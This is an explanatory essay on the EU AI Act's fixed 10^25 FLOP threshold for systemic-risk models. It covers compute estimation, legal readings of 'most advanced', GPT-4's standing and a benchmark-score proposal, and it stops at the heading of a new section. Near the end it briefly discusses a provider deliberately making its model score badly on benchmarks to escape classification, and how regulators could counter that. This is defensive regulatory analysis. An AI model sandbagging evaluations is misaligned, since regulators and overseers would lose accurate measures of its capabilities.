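# When AI models fall behind the frontier: the EU AI Act's fixed 10^25 FLOP line and the loss of systemic-risk status

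## How the EU AI Act singles out the most advanced models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers both AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or recruitment tools, and the large models that many of these products run on. It sets two tiers of duties for model providers. Every provider of a "general-purpose AI model" must document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short.

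Whether a model belongs to the upper tier depends on how it compares with the best existing models. Because such comparisons are difficult, the Act uses the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model as a proxy. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) counts as one of the most advanced unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. Models that crossed this line early have since fallen behind newer ones. Whether they keep their status depends on how they acquired it and which procedures the Act makes available to their providers.

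### Counting the arithmetic of training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to make a model. It is different from the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second.

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer first runs a calculation forward through the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what the model has learned, and then a second calculation backward to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter and the backward pass roughly four. This gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*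 (2025), in which C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which puts it just above the line. A provider can also work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. One worked example in the guidelines assumes H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half of that. At this rate the 300-billion-parameter model would take about six million chip-hours, or 25 days on 10,000 chips.

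Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. For the model above, that margin runs from about 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the 10^25 threshold.

The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments whose results only informed the engineers. The guidelines also exclude the compute used for a "parent" model when a smaller model is trained on the parent's outputs, a technique known as distillation. A distilled model can thus gain much of its parent's ability while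 staying far below the line.

The Commission regards later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training adds to the model's total training compute, and nothing can reduce that total.

Compute is a rough guide to a model's ability, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" in its guidelines. However, it combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers also have to reserve computing capacity before a large training run starts, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the line, whereas they can only forecast its benchmark results until there is a model to test.

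### From general-purpose model to systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or development before their market launch. Article 3 also defines the provider as the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

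To make the definition usable, the guidelines add an indicative criterion, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. In unusual cases, a model's actual characteristics override the criterion. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to meet the definition, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

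The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties of providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties, unless they are systemic-risk models.

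The upper tier depends on two further definitions. One, in Article 3(64), describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Whether a model has high-impact capabilities therefore depends on how it compares with other models, not on a list of dangerous skills or a fixed score.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread widely along the chain of businesses and users that depend on a model. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples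 of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The second definition depends on the first, so systemic risk is defined partly by comparison with the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a danger that weaker models pose to the same degree is not a systemic risk under the Act, however serious it is.

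Article 51 turns these definitions into a legal status. Its first paragraph provides two routes:

- Under point (a), a model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.
- Under point (b), a model is a systemic-risk model if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a), having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

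Under the second paragraph, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so meets point (a), if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has the burden of producing evidence to the contrary. A model below that line can still have high-impact capabilities, and if it does, it also meets point (a).

In practice, the 10^25 FLOP threshold largely determines which models are classified as having systemic risk. Article 51 names no benchmark or score, so the guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for a provider's duty to notify the Commission, unless the Commission adopts other indicators. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act according to this interpretation.

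### Classified and designated models

The Act uses the word "classified" for models on both routes. Keeping the word for the first route is more useful, because the two kinds of status begin and end differently.

Under point (a), a model gains systemic-risk status automatically when it meets the condition, without any official decision, and the extra duties begin at the same time. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit a rebuttal arguing that this particular model should not have the status despite being above the line. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the model keeps the status it already had.

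The Commission designates models individually under point (b), either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the number of business and end users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission can therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that has become very widely used. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can later request a reassessment.

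The Commission may also designate a model that the provider should have notified to it but did not. According to the guidelines, the provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition in point (a), and the provider may face a fine for failing to notify. Although this decision takes the form of a designation, in substance it records a classification that the provider did not report. The provider has no right to request a reassessment, because Article 52(5) covers only designations made on the Annex XIII criteria.

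As a model ages, the route by which it gained systemic-risk status matters a great deal. Every designation rests on a decision that the Commission can revisit, while a classification may rest only on the definition, the presumption and the provider's own notification.

### The extra duties and the fines

Article 55 adds four duties to the basic set. The provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
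- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the development of the model, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, or it can use other means and explain to the Commission why they are adequate. Under the guidelines, the provider must assess and mitigate risk throughout the model's life, which starts with the large pre-training run and includes its time on the market. Because these duties continue after launch, it matters to the provider whether the status ever ends.

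Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, withholds access to a model or ignores a measure that the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, also allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and, in urgent cases, to keep a model off the market as an interim measure.

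These rules took effect in stages. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. By then, those models will have been on the market for at least two years, so the last models to come fully under the duties are also the most likely to have fallen behind the frontier.

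### A relative test and an absolute number

In its guidelines, the Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" in the definition of high-impact capabilities to change as models improve, and it expressly rejects a fixed level. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) does not change with that level. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", and the Commission can amend it, but the figure was still in place in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after the EU's first round of amendments to the Act.

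Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation equals the best models in the world at launch. It meets the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), and its training compute of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP also triggers the presumption that it has them. Some years later, other companies sell far more capable models. The first model no longer matches the most advanced ones, if the comparison is with the models of that later date, but the presumption still applies because its training compute hasn't changed. A modest new model trained with the same amount of compute is in a similar position from its first day on the market. The number of such models grows as long as the frontier advances and the threshold stays fixed.

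## GPT-4 and how far the frontier has moved since

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. It was then the most capable model on the market, and its training compute was probably about twice the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Newer models have since overtaken it by a wide margin, though the size of that margin depends on whether one compares training compute or capabilities.

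### GPT-4's training compute

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the training hardware and the length of the run. GPT-4 is the oldest model on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

The institute rates this estimate as "low-precision". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with the same rating, it gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a factor of three on either side of its central estimate. If the GPT-4 estimate is equally imprecise, the true figure could be from 0.7 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it may fall below the Act's 10^25 line.

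A competitor's statements suggest a higher figure. The start-up Inflection AI reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, and later said that Inflection-2.5 had taken 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 needed at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. However, Inflection may have been guessing at GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 was still very probably above the line, but only OpenAI's own records could establish its compute to within the 30% margin that the Commission allows.

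### The largest training runs since 2023

The table below shows the largest training runs with a public estimate. The estimates come from Epoch AI, except the one for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the New York Times. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the newspaper put that model's training at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27. Parekh also describes it as fifty million times the 18 quintillion calculations used to train GPT-1, which is about 9 × 10^26.

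| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | High precision |
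| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 24 | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | just under 10^27 | about 43 | Newspaper figure |

Four of these models are above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4 may actually be below that level, since the institute thinks its compute could have been as low as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra is close to 10^27 FLOP, which no publicly known training run has passed. Developers have disclosed little about their training runs since mid-2025, so there may be larger runs that aren't publicly known.

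Training runs the size of GPT-4's have become routine. By December 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 of them a month, according to Lee (2025) in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Lee expected a site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

### How long it takes to fall behind

If the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor g each year, a model that was level with them at launch falls n orders of magnitude behind after

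t = n / log10(g) years.

At 4.5-fold annual growth, log10(g) is about 0.65, so the model is one order of magnitude behind after about 1.5 years and two after about 3.1 years.

A rate of 4.5 times a year is slightly cautious. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

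For GPT-4, the formula with 4.5-fold growth predicts a gap of one order of magnitude by about September 2024 and two by April 2026. The first gap opened a little late, in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. According to public figures, no training run has yet reached the 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP needed for the second. GPT-6 Astra is about 1.6 orders of magnitude ahead of GPT-4.

Growth in the largest known training runs has slowed. Compute grew 22-fold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or about fivefold a year, but only about twofold from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, over a period of up to 20 months. Since GPT-4, it has grown roughly threefold a year, or tenfold in a little over two years. This is consistent with the fivefold trend, which is an average since 2020 and so includes the faster early years. Secrecy may also explain part of the slowdown, since one undisclosed run of several times 10^27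 FLOP would put the largest run back on trend.

### Flagships that used less compute

A company's newest model does not always take more compute to train than the one before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra work on the later stages of training than from a larger first stage. Its methods for those later stages were not yet ready for a model as big as GPT-4.5, and it was under pressure from competitors, so it applied them to a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on compute for research, including experiments, probably went up.

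The institute expected GPT-6 to reverse this, and it apparently did. According to the newspaper's figure, GPT-6 Astra used about 14 times the estimated compute of GPT-4.5.

Even so, the best models are often not the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. They included models that had pushed the frontier forward. The figure covers every stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.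 A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used about five times GPT-4's compute. Some of the strongest models of 2026 are therefore less than an order of magnitude ahead of GPT-4 on the Act's measure.

### How developers get more capability from the same compute

Better algorithms and data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, are part of the explanation. A test by Epoch AI gives an idea of how much models can differ. The institute fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, then used them to estimate the compute of models whose true figures it knew. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the Act's line,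 while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen result could be noise. DeepSeek-V2's gap is harder to dismiss, particularly because the curves already left out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family.

More recent evidence comes from pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The figures show that pre-training is still improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from more compute and how much from better methods.

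After pre-training, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Pre-training loss does not reflect this stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so comparing models with equal loss can show what the stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pre-training than o3, with a clearly lower loss, but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

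Reinforcement learning counts towards training compute, but at first it used little. Epoch AI reports that developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later stages. Reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. A second reduction of this size is unlikely, because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning so quickly that it is becoming a large part of total training compute.

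The same techniques produced models that do better when they use more compute to answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and a longer chain often improves the result on hard problems. The compute used for this isn't training compute, so it doesn't count towards the 10^25 FLOP. For this reason, Epoch AI does not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their scores.

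The effect on capability has been large. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the record score rose by 6 points a year with models that do not reason in this way, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026. Capability growth therefore sped up while growth in the largest known training runs slowed.

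### The falling cost of a given score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of running a model that reaches given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

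Other estimates differ a good deal. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year, with rates for other milestones between 9-fold and 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest decline. Its price index, built from some 21,000 posted prices and adjusted for model quality, halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more text per task, which cancelled out the lower prices per unit of text. Zhu tracks the whole market, whereas Roodman looks for the cheapest model that can do a particular job. Roodman's approach better fits the question here, which is how little it now takes to match a former frontier model. Zhu's results are still a reason not to rely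 on any single rate of decline, because excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual figure by more than half.

These are all costs of running models, so they are only indirect evidence about training compute. Cheaper hardware explains a small part of the fall. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, which leaves a factor of nearly nine in the 13-fold annual drop to explain. Smaller models are an obvious candidate, along with better software and thinner profit margins. A smaller model also needs less training compute for the same amount of data, so the fall in running costs suggests that models matching an old frontier tend to need less training compute too, though not how much less.

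### A stronger model below the line

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, is probably a direct example. Epoch AI thinks its training likely took less than 10^25 FLOP, because the model is small. That would be less than half of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI also places its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, below the line, but there is no numerical estimate for any of the three.

According to Epoch AI, o1-mini scored 136.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was the first reasoning model to hold the record. GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than GPT-4, scored 127 on a similar index that Anthropic uses. The two indices are not identical, but they give the larger model o1 nearly the same score, 142.7 on one and 142.5 on the other. The gap of almost ten points leaves little doubt that o1-mini is stronger than GPT-4o, at least on what benchmarks measure.

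In late 2024, the 10^25 FLOP line would thus have covered GPT-4, which was already well behind the frontier, and excluded o1-mini, which was at or near it. Both errors get worse with time, as old models fall further behind and better methods let developers build stronger models below the line.

The provider of an old model above the 10^25 FLOP line may still have duties that no longer serve much purpose, depending on whether the law lets the model's systemic-risk status end. If a strong model falls below the line, its provider has no duty to notify the Commission and may never carry out the risk assessment that the Act requires for the most capable models, unless the Commission or its scientific panel notices the model by other means.

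## The date at which models are compared

GPT-4 matched the most advanced models in March 2023 but falls far short of those of December 2026. Whether it has high-impact capabilities therefore depends on the date of the comparison, and Article 3(64) does not specify which date the European Commission should use. It refers only to the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

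There are three plausible readings:

- On a fixed reading, the level to match is that of the best models on 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The same level applies to every later model.
- On a notification reading, each model has its own level, that of the best models on the day its provider notifies the Commission. Later progress by competitors makes no difference.
- On a rolling reading, the level follows the frontier for as long as the provider sells the model. A model that qualified at launch stops qualifying once others have left it behind.

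If c is a model's capability and F(t) is the level of the most advanced models at time t, the three conditions are:

c ≥ F(1 August 2024), c ≥ F(notification date) and c ≥ F(today).

Because F rises over time, the readings lead to very different numbers of systemic-risk models. Most new models, including small and cheap ones, would soon reach a level fixed in August 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, had overtaken GPT-4o by that September. Fewer new models would qualify under the notification reading, but those that did would never lose systemic-risk status, so the total would still grow. Only the rolling reading keeps the total close to the size of the leading group.

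### The wording of the Act

The word "recorded" implies that somebody has already measured the capabilities, which seems to exclude a comparison with abilities that a developer merely expects of its next model. However, it does not fix the date of the measurement, since a benchmark result from 2024 is still on record in 2026. The European Commission does not seem to attach much weight to the word, because it paraphrased the definition without it in its questions and answers on the final code of practice.

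Recital 111, which explains how the European Commission should classify models, does mention a date. It treats training compute as one useful proxy for capability, given what was known "at the time of entry into force". The date therefore applies to the choice of proxy. Two sentences earlier, the recital repeats the definition of high-impact capabilities without a date. The legislators could have used the same phrase there if they had wanted to fix the comparison at August 2024.

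Other parts of the recital also count against a fixed level. It states that the 10^25 FLOP threshold should be "adjusted over time" and that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The second point is a reason not to rely only on a comparison made at notification, when the least is known about the model. It is weaker support for the rolling reading, because it concerns new knowledge about the model and not its competitors' progress.

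The recital's last sentence allows the Commission to reassess whether a designated model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks. The word "still" fits a status that can lapse as circumstances change. But the sentence covers only designated models, so a lawyer could also argue from it that a classified model's status does not lapse in this way, because the legislators provided for a later review where they wanted one.

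Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". This phrase suggests a level of capability that moves over time rather than one that stays where it was in 2024. The provision's two examples, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, are weaker evidence, because even a fixed level could require amendments. If better algorithms let developers reach the 2024 level with a third of the compute, the Commission would have to cut the compute threshold to a third to keep covering models at that level. The provision leaves open whether a new threshold would also apply to models that providers have already notified.

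The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the guidelines, provides the clearest early support for the rolling reading. It describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. It adds that the set of systemic-risk models may change as the state of the art evolves and society adapts to more advanced models.

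The point about adaptation matters most here because adaptation can make an existing model less dangerous, for example once software companies have fixed the flaws it could find. This suggests that a model could lose its status without itself changing. A moving state of the art, by contrast, could simply mean that new models have to meet a higher standard. However, the document is an informal explanation for the public and does not describe a procedure by which a model would lose its status.

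### What the guidelines settle

The European Commission rejects the fixed reading in paragraph 38 of its July 2025 guidelines because it expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Under paragraph 39, when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission assesses the model's standing "at the time of notification". It considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold and anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, including benchmark scores the provider has measured or forecast.

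The guidelines mention forecasts because a provider may have to notify the Commission before the large pre-training run starts, as soon as it estimates that training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The model does not exist yet at that point, so the Commission has to compare the model's expected capabilities with the frontier on that date.

Comparing models at the date of notification works against a provider that notifies early. Suppose a company notifies a planned model in January and launches it in October. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, or roughly 10 points in nine months. A model that only matches the January record will therefore be about 10 points behind at launch, yet it has high-impact capabilities if models are compared at notification. A provider that notifies late benefits because its model is compared with stronger ones.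 Paragraph 39 makes no exception for late notifications, although the provider risks a fine for the delay.

Paragraph 39 deals only with providers that contest their classification, and it is not a complete interpretation of Article 3(64). A capable model below 10^25 FLOP has no notification date to use, because its provider need not notify it. A notified model can have more than one date, because the provider must notify again if the Commission accepts its arguments and the facts behind them later change substantially.

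The guidelines also don't say how large the leading group is, so "amongst" the most advanced could mean the best three models or the best thirty. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission keeps broad leeway in deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Paragraph 39 also doesn't settle what happens when a model that was among the best at notification later falls behind, which matters more for older models. Paragraph 38 points towards the rolling reading and paragraph 39 towards the notification reading. The two can be reconciled if the level required changes from one notification to the next but stays fixed for each model once it has been notified.

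Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide the matter authoritatively. A provider could bring it before the Court by challenging a Commission decision, such as one rejecting the provider's arguments. The Commission has committed to reviewing its guidelines in light of the Court's rulings and may amend or withdraw them.

### GPT-4 under the three readings

The duty to notify has applied only since 2 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4's release. On the notification reading, GPT-4 can therefore be compared with other models no earlier than that date. The table shows GPT-4 alongside a hypothetical model that matched the frontier when its provider notified it in late 2025 but has since fallen behind.

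| Reading | Models that GPT-4 must match | Does GPT-4 have high-impact capabilities? | Does the model from late 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The best of 1 August 2024, such as GPT-4o | Probably not, unless the leading group is wide | Yes |
| Notification | The best on the notification date, in August 2025 or later | No | Yes |
| Rolling | The best of today | No | No |

GPT-4 probably lacks high-impact capabilities on all three readings, but on the notification reading this is only because of when the duties began to apply. If the duties had applied in March 2023, GPT-4 would have qualified at notification and permanently counted as having high-impact capabilities. The choice between the notification and rolling readings therefore matters less for GPT-4 than for models notified since August 2025, which are only now starting to fall behind.

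None of these answers removes GPT-4's status by itself, because the presumption applies until OpenAI disproves it.

### Reducing benchmark results to one score

Any comparison with a moving frontier needs a way to measure where the frontier is. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose one based on benchmarks. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which had brought together 15 outside experts to advise on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The proposal is not the Commission's position, but the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the experts' studies to inform regulatory work under the Act.

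For their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with ten options per question;
- GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science;
- MATH level 5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a test of basic programming.

A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a single number can summarize much of the difference between models. To find it, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that looks for the weighted sum of the results along which the models differ most. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark i, they take the model's result x, subtract the average m of all tested models and divide by the spread s of the results. The technique then supplies a weight p for each benchmark:

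Score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

With the figures from their sample, this becomes:

Score = 2.60 M + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

M, G, L and H are the results on the four benchmarks, in the order listed above, expressed as fractions (0.735 for 73.5%). GPT-4o's results of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% give a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. A score of zero is the sample average. The score captures 69% of the variation between the models.

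### Where the cut-off lies

The formula ranks models, and the regulator decides which of them are "most advanced" by picking a reference model that it considers borderline. Every model that scores at least as high as the reference model counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an arbitrary example, which puts the cut-off at 0.99. They add that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice.

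With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fails with a score of 0.52, although it was trained with almost four times the compute threshold, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B passes with 1.11 despite being trained with less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B came out the month before the Act entered into force, so a level fixed on that date with GPT-4o as the reference would still have excluded one of the newest large models.

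The order of the models is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. But near the cut-off, small differences decide whether a model meets it. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05, and would have met it by scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond. A regulator using the score would need a margin of error or repeated tests for models this close to the cut-off.

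The data are also rough, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. The small and much older Llama 2 7B has a slightly higher MATH level 5 score than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hardly credible. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled some gaps with statistical estimates, and this may be one of them. The example shows the calculation works, but these scores could not support a legal decision.

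For actual use, they recommend adding two tests of longer programming and machine-learning tasks that a model carries out with tools. Testing would stop early for weak models to save money. For example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, though this figure is also only illustrative.

### Recomputing the level every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months. The regulator would replace any benchmark on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, because that benchmark no longer distinguishes them. It would also raise the cut-off so that it again falls between the weakest of the most advanced models and the strongest of the rest.

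Adding newer and better models to the sample raises the averages and so lowers the score of every older model. By itself this does not change who qualifies, because the averages cancel out when one model is compared with another:

Score(A) − Score(B) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ(A) − xᵢ(B)) / sᵢ

If the reference model stays the same, its score falls along with the others. New weights or new benchmarks can reorder models with similar scores, but an old model loses its place mainly because the regulator decides to use a stronger reference, which raises the level.

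That decision can have a large effect. If the regulator replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview, which scores 2.79, only two of the nine qualifying models, o1-preview and o3-mini, would still qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect such results and accept that some models "may no longer be considered to have high-impact capabilities" after an update. Their method therefore follows the rolling reading, but they do not argue that the Act requires that reading. They also leave open whether their score is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

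Each new benchmark also has to be run on the older models so that their scores can be compared with those of newer ones. This should be feasible. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exclude or shorten any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one engineer more than three days.

Cheating is a bigger concern, because a provider might deliberately let its model do badly to fall below the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions and use the regulator's own result where it is substantially higher than the provider's. They also rely on reputation, since customers notice a poor score. That deterrent is much weaker for an old model, because its provider already has a better one to sell and may welcome proof that the old one has fallen behind.

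## A new model just above 10^25 FLOP

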